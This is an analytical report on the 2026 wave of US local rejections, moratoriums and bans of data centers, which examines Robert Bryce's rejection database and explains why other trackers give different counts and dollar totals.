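# The 2026 US Movement Against Data Centers: How It Is Counted and How It Is Explained

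## Data centers and the powers local governments have over them

A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment they need. These servers store bank records and run email, websites and AI chatbots. In 2026, hundreds of American cities, counties and townships fought over plans for new data centers, and many turned a project down, temporarily stopped taking applications, or banned data centers altogether. City councils and county boards made most of these decisions, because local governments in the United States largely control what landowners may build and where. How effective a local refusal is therefore depends on what the developer needs from the place and what the local government has the legal power to withhold.

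### What a data center needs from a place

*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott 2026), a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, describes a typical data center. Rows of racks hold the servers. Some servers use general-purpose processors, while those that run AI rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Batteries and backup generators keep the data center running during a power outage. The chips give off intense heat, so the operator has to cool them constantly, with chilled air in older buildings and often with liquid piped straight to the chips in newer AI ones.

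Companies have run data centers for decades, mostly at a modest scale. Scott puts a typical company's own data center at 5 to 10 megawatts of power, and a hyperscale data center (a very large one for a major technology company) at 100. AI pushed developers toward hyperscale centers because training a model and running it for millions of users takes enormous numbers of GPUs, which companies increasingly house together at large central sites. Each rack also draws far more power than it used to. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and that by 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households.

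A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year (100 megawatts × 8,760 hours). The average American household uses 10,791 kilowatt-hours a year, so the data center uses as much electricity as about 81,000 homes, which is Scott's figure. The IEA gives 100,000 homes, which would imply somewhat lower household use. Both figures assume full power every hour of the year; at 70 percent of capacity, Scott's figure falls to about 57,000. Some proposals are far larger than 100 megawatts. In Saline Township, Michigan, the utility DTE Electric has approval to serve a 1,383-megawatt project, which by the same calculation would use as much electricity as more than 1.1 million homes.

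A campus of this kind can cover several hundred acres, and developers usually want it near a city. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers (about 40 miles) of a city of at least 100,000 people. The site also needs a connection to the grid, which developers value more than almost anything else. One Chicago developer told Levy (2026), in *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, that firms worried about a zoning defeat now consider selling a property once they have secured power for it.

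Water use depends on the cooling design. Scott cites an estimate of 5 million gallons a day for hyperscale sites, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people uses. A closed-loop system, which recirculates its coolant, needs much less. Backup generators, often diesel, produce exhaust and noise.

Thirty-six states offer tax subsidies specifically for data centers, according to a count by the advocacy group Good Jobs First, which Scott reports. In return, the locality gets mostly revenue, since a hyperscale site may employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito 2026), a working paper on the law of local moratoriums. The revenue can be very large. One project in Matthews, North Carolina, a suburb of Charlotte, would have funded half the municipal budget.

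### How a proposal moves through local government

The power to regulate land belongs to the states, as part of the "police power" to protect health, safety and welfare, and each state gives some of it to local governments through zoning laws. Bommarito sorts the states by two doctrines. Under home rule, a city may act unless the state has forbidden it. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government may do only what the state has authorized. Many states mix the two. Virginia applies Dillon's Rule strictly, so Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully pause applications. It required new data centers to apply for a special exception instead.

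A developer usually begins by taking an option on land, paying the owner for the right to buy it later at an agreed price. The public may not hear about this. In Hermantown, Minnesota, state, county, city and utility officials knew of a proposed data center campus for a year before the city released emails that confirmed it, in response to an environmental group's public records request. Such requests are about the only tool opponents have at this stage.

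The next step depends on the land's zoning. If the zone already allows data centers "by right", the developer needs no discretionary vote, and residents have few decisions to contest. Otherwise the developer must ask for a rezoning or a special permit, which normally requires public notice, a planning commission review, a hearing, and a vote by elected officials who depend on residents' votes. This process gives opponents their best chance to stop a project. An organizer at the Citizens Action Coalition counted more than a dozen projects in Indiana alone that lost rezoning petitions.

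Project Blue, a 290-acre campus near Tucson, Arizona, shows that a proposal can be denied a local approval and still continue. The site was on unincorporated land, and Pima County had already approved the zoning. But the developer wanted city water, which required Tucson to annex the land. In August 2025 the city council unanimously refused. The developer then replaced its water-cooled design with a closed-loop one, and by December it had an agreement with Tucson Electric for 286 megawatts. Scott's brief correctly lists the vote under "Local Council Rejections", even though the project continued.

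Councils mostly cannot control electricity contracts like that one, because state utility commissions oversee them. A commission can set demanding terms, as Michigan's did when it approved a tariff for loads above 100 megawatts with 15-year contracts, exit fees and a minimum bill of 80 percent of contracted demand. Local bodies often control water and sewer service. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, describes how the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, near Detroit, began a one-year halt on water and sewer service for data centers in April 2026, which blocked a project of the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

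Both sides of a data center dispute go to court after local governments vote. Judges usually defer to the local government if the merits of a zoning decision are "fairly debatable", but developers have still sued in places including Saline Township and Chatham County, North Carolina. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a developer in Imperial County, California, argues that community opposition alone cannot amount to the "current and immediate threat" that state law requires for an emergency pause.

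Opponents can also win in court, but those wins may be temporary. In November 2025, a court decision stopped a 900,000-square-foot project in western New York, where the Tonawanda Seneca Nation had brought a series of legal challenges. The developer returned the next month with a plan for 2.2 million square feet.

### The kinds of local action

News reports use the words for these outcomes loosely. They have distinct meanings here:

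- A *rejection* is a formal decision by a public body to refuse a particular project. The city council of Lewiston, Maine, voted down an 85,000-square-foot data center in December 2025.
- A *restriction* is a rule that applies to data centers in general and not to one project. Groton, Connecticut, has forbidden any larger than 12,500 square feet since 2023. Moratoriums and bans are restrictions as well.
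- A *moratorium* is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications. Denver adopted a one-year moratorium in May 2026, as States Newsroom's *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* (2026) reported.
- A *ban* forbids data centers with no end date. Peculiar, Missouri, wrote them out of its zoning ordinance in October 2024, after a developer proposed a $1.2 billion campus there.
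- A *withdrawal* is a developer's own decision to drop a project. The company Deep Green pulled its plan for downtown Lansing, Michigan, in April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).
- A *referendum* is a popular vote on a law or decision that a government has already adopted. A ballot measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, which Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* lists, proposed voter approval for developments above $450 million. (Reporters often call any ballot question a referendum, including ones like Janesville's that create a new rule.)

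Some cases are hard to classify. In Matthews, the developers took their project off the agenda after the mayor told them that the council would vote it down unanimously, so the project was formally withdrawn but effectively rejected. Bommarito's inventory from April 2026 lists a two-year moratorium in Marshall County, Indiana, while a National League of Cities tracker that Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) summarized in August lists a permanent ban there. The county may have changed its rule in between, or the compilers may have classified the same rule differently.

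Moratoriums are much more common than bans, and the law treats them as a planning tool. To be valid, a moratorium must be temporary, and officials must use the time to study the problem and write rules. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that two successive moratoriums near Lake Tahoe, totaling about 32 months, did not automatically oblige the government to compensate landowners, though it advised special skepticism toward moratoriums longer than a year. The median length in Bommarito's sample is 365 days. WilmerHale suggests that the pause may matter less to a developer than the permanent rules that result from it.

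### Tulsa's nine-month pause

Tulsa, Oklahoma, had attracted several large data center projects by early 2026 with its relatively cheap energy, land and water. The city's zoning code classed data centers as light industry, a category for businesses that cause no noise or vibration beyond their own lot. Councilor Laura Bellis told The Frontier, in *Why Tulsa is hitting pause on data centers*, that hyperscale sites do not fit that description. She proposed a 365-day moratorium. The draft ordinance, printed in OK Energy Today's *Tulsa city council asked to implement data center moratorium* (2026), would bar the city from accepting or processing applications and from issuing building permits.

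The Tulsa City Council unanimously passed a nine-month moratorium on new data centers on March 25, after 19 people spoke in favor (Tulsa Flyer, 2026). Councilor Phil Lakin, who worried about scaring off business, had asked for 90 days with an option to extend. The moratorium exempted Project Clydesdale, which was already under construction in north Tulsa, and the first two phases of Project Anthem in the east, although the second phase still needed planning approval.

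The councilors voted unanimously but disagreed considerably about data centers. Lakin wanted the city to stay "open for business" and pointed to property tax and franchise fees. Councilor Jackie Dutton opposed data centers in Tulsa, mainly because developers were putting them in the city's poorer districts, and would have backed an indefinite moratorium. Lakin credited the unanimous vote to the compromises. In a count of local restrictions, Tulsa will appear as one, the same as a town that banned data centers permanently. Its councilors will each give a different reason for the city's decision.

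### From late 2025 to December 2026

- November and December 2025: Pittsfield and Howell townships adopted the first moratoriums of a Michigan wave. In Howell the developer of a proposed $1 billion campus later withdrew.
- February 2026: The Baltimore County Council in Maryland unanimously paused permits, as Thompson and Richesin (2026), in *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*, recount. Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a pause the same month.
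- March: The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma banned data centers on its land on March 7. Tulsa followed with its pause on March 25.
- April: Oklahoma City voted unanimously on April 21 to stop taking applications, a decision set out in the City of Oklahoma City's *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Bangor, Maine, Morgan County, Illinois, and Orange County, North Carolina, also adopted moratoriums. Maine's legislature passed a statewide one, which the governor vetoed.
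- May: Besides Denver, the Illinois cities of Bloomington and Normal paused for six months, and Huron County, Michigan, for three years. Cheyenne, Wyoming, held a long hearing and decided against a pause.
- June to August: Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day moratorium and Lansing one of 182 days. By early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*.
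- October: Memphis turned down a one-year moratorium and chose a shorter one, as CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* reported. Charlotte extended its pause, again unanimously, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026).
- November and December: Oklahoma City extended its moratorium through December 2027, Fieldcamp (2026), in *City Council extends pause on new data centers through end of 2027*, reported. The Tulsa suburb of Broken Arrow extended its own a week later, according to Potter (2026), in *Tulsa councilors likely to pass data center moratorium extension*. At the start of December Tulsa's council looked likely to extend through 2027 and expected to finish its new rules by March 31, as Tomlinson (2026), in *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027*, wrote.

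The April moratoriums continued a rise that was already well under way. Bommarito counts 59 local moratoriums in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Those figures include some that were only proposed and a few aimed at solar farms or batteries, but the great majority concern data centers, and the increase is too large for these exceptions to explain.

Two texts from April 2026 gave early answers to how many communities had rejected data centers and why. In *AI Rejected*, Robert Bryce (2026), a journalist from Tulsa who has covered land-use fights over energy for 16 years, listed the year's rejections and restrictions and compared them with the nearly 1,200 he had recorded against wind, solar and battery projects. An essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams argued that the movement was winning across party lines because people could see what they stood to lose where they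 lived.

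## Robert Bryce's list and its comparison with wind and solar rejections

Bryce, a Texas-based author, film producer and podcaster, had counted rejected wind and solar projects for more than a decade before he turned to data centers. He openly sides with opponents of renewable energy. In 2021, American Experiment, a conservative think tank, published *Not In Our Backyard*, his report on rural opposition to wind and solar. In *Introducing The Global Renewable Rejection Database* (2025), he argued that wind and solar will never supply the electricity the American economy needs because there is not enough land. He titled another post *NY Times Prints More Alt-Energy Propaganda As Renewable Rejections Hit 1,200* (2026).

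His view of data centers is more mixed. In *Top 10 Reasons Why Communities Are Fighting Data Centers*, he writes that he uses AI every day and is not against it, and he takes seriously the worry that the United States could lose the AI race to China. He also mentions that his daughter lost an online writing job to AI, and he is not fond of "Silicon Valley oligarchs". A long list of rejections helps his case against wind and solar. He has less obvious reason to inflate the data center list, though a longer list would make a better story.

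### How the list grew

Bryce published his first list of data center fights on December 10, 2025, in *The Data Center Backlash Is Global*. He and a researcher in Berlin had found more than two dozen American cases. On February 25, 2026, he launched a companion list for Europe in *Europe To Big Tech*. By then he had added more than a dozen American entries, only six of them from 2026.

In the April compendium, which is mostly behind a paywall, Bryce wrote that 2026 had already brought more rejections and restrictions than all of 2025. In a May article for *The Spectator*, *How anti-data center activists are taking on Big Tech* (2026), he put the total for the first four months of the year at more than 70. In the week after May 15, he announced an improved version of the list, the Data Center Rejection Database, as a free, searchable website. A search of the database at that time returned 9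 American rejections and restrictions for 2024, 49 for 2025, and 89 for 2026 so far.

Part of this growth comes from Bryce searching more thoroughly. In December he knew of roughly two dozen American cases from all years. By May he had 58 for 2024 and 2025 alone, and new cases from the last three weeks of December can account for only a few of the extra 30 or so. If his 2025 count is still missing cases, the rise to 2026 is smaller than it looks. But his 2026 count is surely missing cases too, since he writes that he is struggling to keep up and asks readers to send him any he has missed. A severalfold rise is still hard to doubt, since Bommarito's separate count of moratoriums also shows one.

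The figure of 89 is from spring 2026 and is now far out of date. Burke's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*, written for the technology news site The Information, reported more than 500 active local bans at the start of August, including temporary ones. Towns and counties had passed more than 150 of them in July.

### What counts as an entry

Bryce counts both rejections and restrictions. One entry is a hearing examiner's denial of a permit for a proposed AI data center in Pocatello, Idaho, after more than 60 people spoke against the project at a hearing and three spoke for it. Another is Tulsa's nine-month pause. Bryce sometimes calls the entries 89 data centers or 89 rejections, but neither is quite right, because a moratorium may stop several proposals or none.

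Bryce's 2026 figures exclude withdrawals, which include some of the opponents' largest victories. In April 2026 the developer Compass Datacenters withdrew its plans for an 800-acre project in Prince William County, Virginia, nearly three times the size of Project Blue in Arizona, after what Bryce quotes as "intense pushback from local residents". The project is not part of the total of 89 because no public body refused it, although a six-month pause in a township where nobody has proposed a data center is counted.

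A company can withdraw a project minutes before it would have been rejected. In September 2025, Google withdrew its request to rezone 468 acres in Indianapolis for a data center just before the City-County Council was due to vote. Hundreds of people had come to protest, filling two overflow rooms, and Axios reported that the rezoning was likely to fail. Had Google waited, Bryce would probably have had a rejection to record. He opened his first article on data centers with this case and wrote of "rejections or restrictions" from Indianapolis to Dublin, so he may have applied the rule less strictly to 2025. If he did, his totals understate the rise since then.

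There is still a good reason to leave withdrawals out. A vote has a date and a public record, but a developer may drop a project because of the neighbors, the lenders or the power supply, and will not always say which.

The list also does not measure how much opposition there is. On May 4, about 900 people came to a commission meeting in Box Elder County, Utah, over Stratos, a 40,000-acre data center campus that the television investor Kevin O'Leary is promoting. According to Bryce, the crowd jeered so persistently that the three commissioners left the hall, continued the meeting on Zoom, and approved the project unanimously. About 6,000 people in Utah then signed a letter urging the governor to veto it. The count includes none of this opposition because the commission approved the project.

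Anyone compiling monthly or quarterly totals also has to decide whether to date a moratorium from its announcement or its adoption. Denver, for example, announced its moratorium in February 2026 and adopted it in May.

### Twenty years of renewables and five months of data centers

Bryce's Renewable Rejection Database covers wind, solar and battery projects worldwide since 2003, while his data center list covers one country for less than five months. The database had nearly 1,200 entries when he wrote the April compendium and 1,202 by late May. That is more than 13 times the 89 on the data center list, but the difference in scope makes the ratio a poor measure of relative opposition. Bryce explained the database's scope in September 2025 in *Belgian Wind Project Vetoed; Global Total Of Renewable Rejections Hits 1,104*, when it held 584 entries for wind, 448 for solar and 72 for batteries.

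The 1,202 entries span the 23 years and some months since the start of 2003, an average of about 51 a year, but this understates the recent pace. Bryce began keeping a list only around 2010, his American database dates from 2015, and his separate list for other countries initially went back only to 2023, so coverage of the early years is probably sparse.

It is better to take two of his dated totals and divide the difference by the time between them. In September 2024, Bryce, in *Tally Of US Wind & Solar Rejections Hits 735*, gave the American total since 2015. By May 31, 2025 it had reached 814, according to Bryce, in *Global Tally Of Alt-Energy Rejections Passes 1,000*. That is 79 more in 251 days, or about 115 a year. The same arithmetic gives the other rates here:

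| What Bryce counted | Period | Entries | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wind and solar | 2015 to September 2024 | 735 | 76 |
| US wind and solar | January to September 2024 | 93 | 128 |
| US wind and solar | September 2024 to May 2025 | 79 | 115 |
| Wind, solar and batteries worldwide | September 2025 to May 2026 | 96 | about 145 |
| US data centers | 2025 | 49 | 49 |
| US data centers | January to late May 2026 | 89 | about 230 |

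These figures support Bryce's claim that 2026 was something new. In 2025, American communities probably still rejected wind and solar projects more than twice as often as data centers. In early 2026, data centers were rejected at roughly double the most recent American pace for wind and solar, and about 1.6 times the worldwide pace for wind, solar and batteries combined.

These rates are rough. The last one assumes that the spring's pace would hold all year. Those calculated by subtracting totals reflect when Bryce added entries, which may be well after a council voted. The summer 2025 totals can't be used to estimate a rate. The worldwide total rose by 93 in under four months, but Bryce was merging three databases at the time and may have added older cases.

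The entries also differ in size. The 584th wind entry is a single 200-meter turbine near the Belgian town of Loppem that drew 882 objections from residents. Bryce has not always described the unit the same way, either. In an earlier column, he reported that at least 325 "government entities" had rejected or restricted wind projects since 2015. A county that refused three wind farms would count once by that measure but three times in a list of rejections.

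In the April compendium, Bryce also made a narrower comparison, writing that American data center rejections in 2026 already nearly equaled wind project rejections worldwide in 2025. This is fairer than the comparison with 1,200 in one way, since it sets a few months against a single year. It even favors wind, because the wind count covers a longer period and the whole world.

But Bryce compared data centers with wind, which by 2025 was drawing fewer rejections than solar and so was easier for data centers to overtake. From January to September 2024 he recorded 35 American rejections or restrictions of wind and 58 of solar. In England, Ireland and Scotland he recorded 48 in roughly the first eight months of 2025, 32 of them for solar. Wind had been the more common target not long before, accounting for 389 of the 523 American entries in New Geography's *Blowback!* (2023).

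The number of projects that councils reject also depends on how many developers propose. Heatmap News, a site that covers energy and climate, found almost 100 contested data center projects in an early count. As with renewables, it found the most opposition where developers proposed and built the most, which is why Virginia came first. The Washington Examiner's *Hundreds of power projects scrapped this year* (2025) reported that developers canceled hundreds of planned power projects in 2025, including large solar farms and offshore wind farms. It blamed the Trump administration's crackdown on renewables, local pushback and trouble connecting to the grid. A wind farm that its developer abandons because of federal policy may never come before a county board. Data center rejections may have overtaken wind and solar rejections partly because local officials had more data centers and fewer wind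 and solar projects to vote on.

### Why 89 and 769 do not give a rejection rate

Alongside his 89, Bryce cites data from the provider Aterio showing that 769 data centers, with a combined capacity of 58 gigawatts, were under construction in the United States in May 2026. He recounts a conversation with a friend who feared that the backlash would make America lose its lead in AI, and uses the figure to show that a great deal of building continues.

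A rejection rate is the number of proposals refused divided by the number decided over the same period. Dividing the 89 refusals by the 769 data centers under construction gives 11.6 percent, but this is not a rejection rate. The 769 include none of the refused projects, because a data center under construction has generally obtained the local approvals it needed. Adding the 89 to the denominator lowers the figure to 10.4 percent but still leaves out approved projects that have not broken ground.

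The two numbers also differ in timing, because Bryce's 89 is a count of decisions over about 20 weeks, while Aterio's 769 is the number of data centers under construction at one moment. Some of those may have won approval years earlier. If every data center took twice as long to build, about twice as many would be under construction at any moment, and the supposed rejection rate would fall by about half without any council voting differently.

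And the 89 includes moratoriums and bans, which are not decisions on proposals at all.

Calculating a rejection rate requires knowing how many proposals were made and what happened to them. In a hypothetical state, developers bring 50 proposals to county governments in a year. The counties approve 30 and reject 10, and the developers withdraw the other 10 before a vote. The rejection rate is 10 out of 40 decided proposals, or 25 percent. If withdrawals count as defeats, 20 out of 50 proposals failed, or 40 percent. Neither calculation uses the number of data centers under construction in the state.

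Bryce's larger claim about wind and solar has the same problem. He says his hundreds of examples prove that conflicts over land are "the binding constraint" on the growth of both in the United States. A list of refusals cannot prove this without data on approvals and some way to separate local opposition from the federal policies and grid problems that also stop projects. The list does establish the weaker claim that local refusals are common and widespread.

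### Other evidence on renewable restrictions, and Bryce's critics

Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law keeps a separate record of local restrictions on renewable energy. Its June 2024 report identified at least 395 in 41 states. Bryce's US total was 735 that September, including 193 entries in Ohio, more than a quarter of the total. He complained that Columbia was ignoring hundreds of restrictions even though it acknowledged his database as a source.

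The gap is less damning than Bryce makes it sound. His 735 includes refusals of single projects as well as general rules, while the Columbia figure he quotes is for restrictions, so both totals could be accurate. Columbia drew on his database, so its figure is not a fully independent check on his. Bryce routinely accuses researchers at elite universities of playing down rural opposition, but those at Columbia found his entries good enough to use.

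In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 survey of developers, which Bryce reports in the same article, 68 percent agreed that community opposition was more of a problem than it had been five years before, and 49 percent strongly agreed that they expected it to become more of an issue. These answers suggest that the growth of Bryce's list reflects an increase in opposition that people in the industry had noticed themselves. They are still opinions, though, and developers may have reasons to blame local opposition for a failed project.

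Two researchers at Germany's Research Institute for Sustainability reached a similar conclusion about motives in a 2025 paper in *Energy Strategy Reviews*. They found that most Germans support the energy transition, but individual projects often meet local resistance. They traced much of this resistance to specific local concerns and resentment of distant elites. Bryce mocked them at length for stating the obvious, though their findings support his own account.

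The critics Bryce answers in his posts dispute his interpretation but not the individual entries. One of them, the writer Vince Beiser, objected to a passage on how little the national press covers these conflicts. Bryce revised the article the next day and acknowledged that the *New York Times* and National Public Radio had covered some of them.

A more serious dispute is about who is behind the opposition. Bryce says that the Sierra Club and the news site Canary Media blame a right-wing conspiracy for the resistance to renewables, and that other supporters of wind and solar accuse opponents of taking oil and gas money. He replies that in nearly 15 years of reporting he has seen no such conspiracy, though he does see an informal one among the banks, law firms and environmental groups that favor wind and solar. He now hears the same argument from the right about data centers. The group Power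 the Future asked two members of Congress to investigate what it called a billionaire-funded and possibly foreign-backed campaign against them. Bryce calls such claims "bogus" and tells doubters to watch the videos of the Box Elder County crowd.

He is at least consistent, but a crowd shows only that many local people care. It is little evidence of who helped them organize, in Utah or anywhere else. This matters for a count because one good organizer can produce many entries. Heatmap News' *Why New York State Suddenly Has So Many Solar Restrictions* (2026) reported on December 3 that local restrictions on solar power had surged in the state that year, and that a renewables group alleges a single activist may be behind the surge. If the group is right, those towns did not all arrive at the same idea separately, though their officials still had to adopt each law.

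### How alike the two kinds of fight are

Bryce has changed his mind about which concerns the two fights share. In December 2025, he said people opposed data centers for reasons similar to those for opposing wind and solar, including neighborhoods, property values, water, electricity costs and distrust of big business. By April, he was describing water and electricity prices as two "hot-button issues" that data centers have in addition to the usual worries about neighborhoods, property values, views and noise. He also added distrust of Big Tech and fear of losing jobs to AI, and cited a study on data centers as heat islands, though he toned down his description after reading a critic. In May, he wrote that the opposition to wind and solar was "exactly like" the opposition to data centers, though in the same article he called the hostility to data centers unlike anything he had seen in four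 decades.

These statements are more consistent than they seem. He finds that people behave similarly in both cases when they see a threat to their neighborhood, banding together and putting aside differences of party and class, but that the number of people who feel threatened differs.

His reporting on wind illustrates the first point. The Lava Ridge project in southern Idaho would put 241 turbines on 104,000 acres of federal land, near a site that commemorates the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. A county commissioner told state legislators that Democrats, Republicans, Libertarians and conservationists all opposed it, and the Idaho House unanimously passed a resolution against it. In Oklahoma in 2024, Jim Shaw, a Republican newcomer, beat a four-term incumbent by nearly 10 percentage points. Shaw told Bryce that his opposition to wind was one of the main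 reasons he won.

Property values are another shared worry, and there is evidence that wind turbines lower them. Bryce cites a 2019 study by the German research institute RWI, which used the asking prices of more than 2.7 million houses. Single-family homes lost an average of 7 percent of their value when a turbine began operating within a kilometer, and the effect disappeared at 8 kilometers. RWI attributed the loss to the turbines' noise and appearance. A data center can also be noisy, but it does not tower over the countryside as a turbine does, so the study does not show how a data center affects the value of nearby homes.

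The differences are less clear-cut than they appear in the April list. Electricity prices are one supposed difference, but Bryce also blames renewable energy for the steep rise in New York's utility bills. Water comes up in solar fights too. In September 2025 the council in Cork, Ireland, refused a 432-acre solar park partly because the developer had not supplied enough data on water flow and drainage. That concern was about runoff, whereas residents near a proposed data center usually worry that it will use up their water supply. Bryce writes that the water problem may be exaggerated and that studies finding no effect on power bills may be accurate, but he claims that people believe in these harms and vote accordingly.

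The general popularity of wind and solar may be a sharper difference. American Experiment's summary of *Not In Our Backyard* concedes that renewable energy is popular, citing polls in which roughly seven in ten Americans favor expanding wind power and eight in ten favor expanding solar. In the April compendium, Bryce cites a poll in which 65 percent opposed data centers in their own communities. The polls measure different things, since someone can want more solar power in the country but none next door. Still, a wind developer can appeal to a cause that most of the audience supports, while a data center developer may have no such cause.

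Geography may explain some of the breadth that impresses Bryce. Wind and solar farms need open country, and he describes the fight against them as rural. Developers usually want data centers near cities, so both farm counties and the city councils of Tulsa, Denver and Indianapolis have had to deal with them. A movement that includes cities and farm counties will have more Democrats than one mostly in farm counties, even if people in each place object for the same reasons.

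## Why other counts give different totals

Bryce counts votes and rules, while most other widely quoted totals are counts of projects, and these differ by more than a factor of three. For the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, the data service of Heatmap News, counted 20 cancellations worth $41.7 billion. Both totals may be correct, because only the first includes delayed projects, and a project that a council has paused may still go ahead.

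### Who is counting, and what

Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects and combines stopped and delayed ones in a single total. A campus that a council has permanently refused therefore counts the same as one waiting out a six-month moratorium. The group publishes a short free summary of each quarter, but does not explain there how long a delay must last or how large a part opposition must have played for a project to count, or what it does when a developer has named no price. It sells the rest of its work. Its report on the second quarter of 2025 was priced at $2,500 (Data Center Watch, 2025), and for early 2026 it offered a ten-slide presentation and a longer report, priced on request, with data on each project.

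Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro found local opposition ended two projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, 21 of them in the second half of the year. Those 25 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. Heatmap also found that people were contesting at least 99 of 770 planned data centers, and estimated that about 40 percent of projects facing sustained opposition are eventually canceled. If all 99 fights were sustained, that would mean about 40 cancellations, and Heatmap Pro later recorded half that many in a single quarter.

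Relae, a climate consultancy called Carbon Direct until the second half of 2026, publishes its rules in full, so its tracker is the easiest to assess. Relae also has a commercial interest in the subject. Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked* (2026) ends by offering to help developers judge the risk of opposition before they choose a site, and the company names Microsoft as a client.

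The rules are in a white paper by Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*. A project must be American and meant for AI, with at least 100 megawatts of announced load if the developer has disclosed a figure. It must have stopped or stalled since January 2024, and community opposition must have been "a primary or substantial cause". By May 15, 2026, 46 projects in 20 states qualified. Developers had withdrawn 20, and another 14 were stalled. Public bodies had denied seven and zoned out three, and three had come back in modified form. (These add up to 47, so one project probably appears twice.)

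*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 stopped projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The 16 projects were worth $64 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) lists seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals, so public bodies ended 11 of the 16. In the white paper, by contrast, developers gave up on about two-thirds of the projects that had definitely ended. The numbers are small, but they suggest that officials had become more willing to refuse projects, or developers more willing to make officials vote.

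Sightline Climate, a market data firm, mainly tracks whether data centers open on time. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the firm listed 140 projects, totaling 16 gigawatts, due to open that year and expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be late. Opposition was one of several causes, along with shortages of power and grid equipment. Sightline's database then held only nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

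Other outlets turned this into the claim that half of America's 2026 data centers had been canceled or delayed. But Latitude Media (2026) made clear that the 16 gigawatts were worldwide, and Sightline was forecasting delays. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, also dispute the underlying data. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data center forecasts to investors and technology companies. Sightline had found about 5 gigawatts under construction for 2026, but they say, based on satellite images, that the two largest technology companies alone were building more than that in the United States.

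The Information, a subscription news site that also sells a database of AI data centers, counts rules. Its headline *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gives a lower figure than the site's August count of more than 500, probably because the headline came earlier. Without the bans passed in July, the August count falls to roughly 350.

### The first quarter of 2026 side by side

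Only Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro have comparable totals for the quarter. The other rows show the nearest period available. One of them gives the count from *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) by Uptime Intelligence, the research arm of a company that advises data center operators.

| Tracker | What it counts | Do delays count? | Period | Count | Announced value |
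|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed by opposition | Yes | January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Projects canceled after opposition | No | January to March 2026 | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Uptime Intelligence | Projects canceled, or unlikely to go ahead, after opposition | Partly | First six weeks of 2026 | 4 canceled, 4 unlikely | None given |
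| Sightline Climate | Canceled projects in its database | Separately | As of February 2026 | 9 | None given |
| Relae | AI projects stopped or stalled by opposition | Yes | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| Bommarito | Local moratoriums, including some proposals | Not applicable | January to April 2026 | 130 | Not applicable |
| Bryce | Rejections and restrictions | Not applicable | January to late May 2026 | 89 | Not applicable |

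If all 20 of Heatmap Pro's cancellations are also among Data Center Watch's 75 projects, 55 projects worth about $88 billion remain. These are projects that opponents had delayed but not stopped, or that Heatmap Pro had missed or attributed to another cause. For 2025, Data Center Watch counted 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to a May article in Fortune (2026), and Heatmap Pro counted 25 cancellations, which leaves 23 projects under the same assumption. Cancellations would then make up about half of Data Center Watch's total in 2025 and only about a quarter in early 2026.

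Most of the surge, then, was in projects that had not been canceled, which fits the spread of moratoriums. A one-year pause puts a project on Data Center Watch's list immediately, but Heatmap Pro doesn't record the project until the developer drops it.

The trackers are not fully independent of one another. Relae took its candidate projects partly from Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro, then tested each one against its own rules. Its white paper reports that cancellations quadrupled, from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 more by May 2026. Those figures add up to at least 51, which is more than the 46 projects in its tracker, and 14 of those 46 had stalled rather than been cancelled. Gutierrez cites Heatmap's January article for the trend, and the yearly figures are identical to Heatmap's. Uptime Intelligence repeats them too, so the quadrupling is one finding that several organizations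 have quoted.

### What the dollar totals measure

Relae values a project at the developer's own figure, or at the midpoint if a range is given. Otherwise it assumes $12 million per megawatt, or $1,750 per square foot if the capacity is unknown. It assigns no value to the 11 projects that have none of this information.

The choice of figure can greatly change a project's estimated value. For Amazon's project in Warrenton, Virginia, the only disclosed sum was the $39 million price of the land. Relae instead estimated $385 million from the building's 220,000 square feet. For the Balico campus in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, it used the developer's figure of $8.85 billion for the full plan. An estimate based on the 300 megawatts disclosed for the first phase would have been $3.6 billion.

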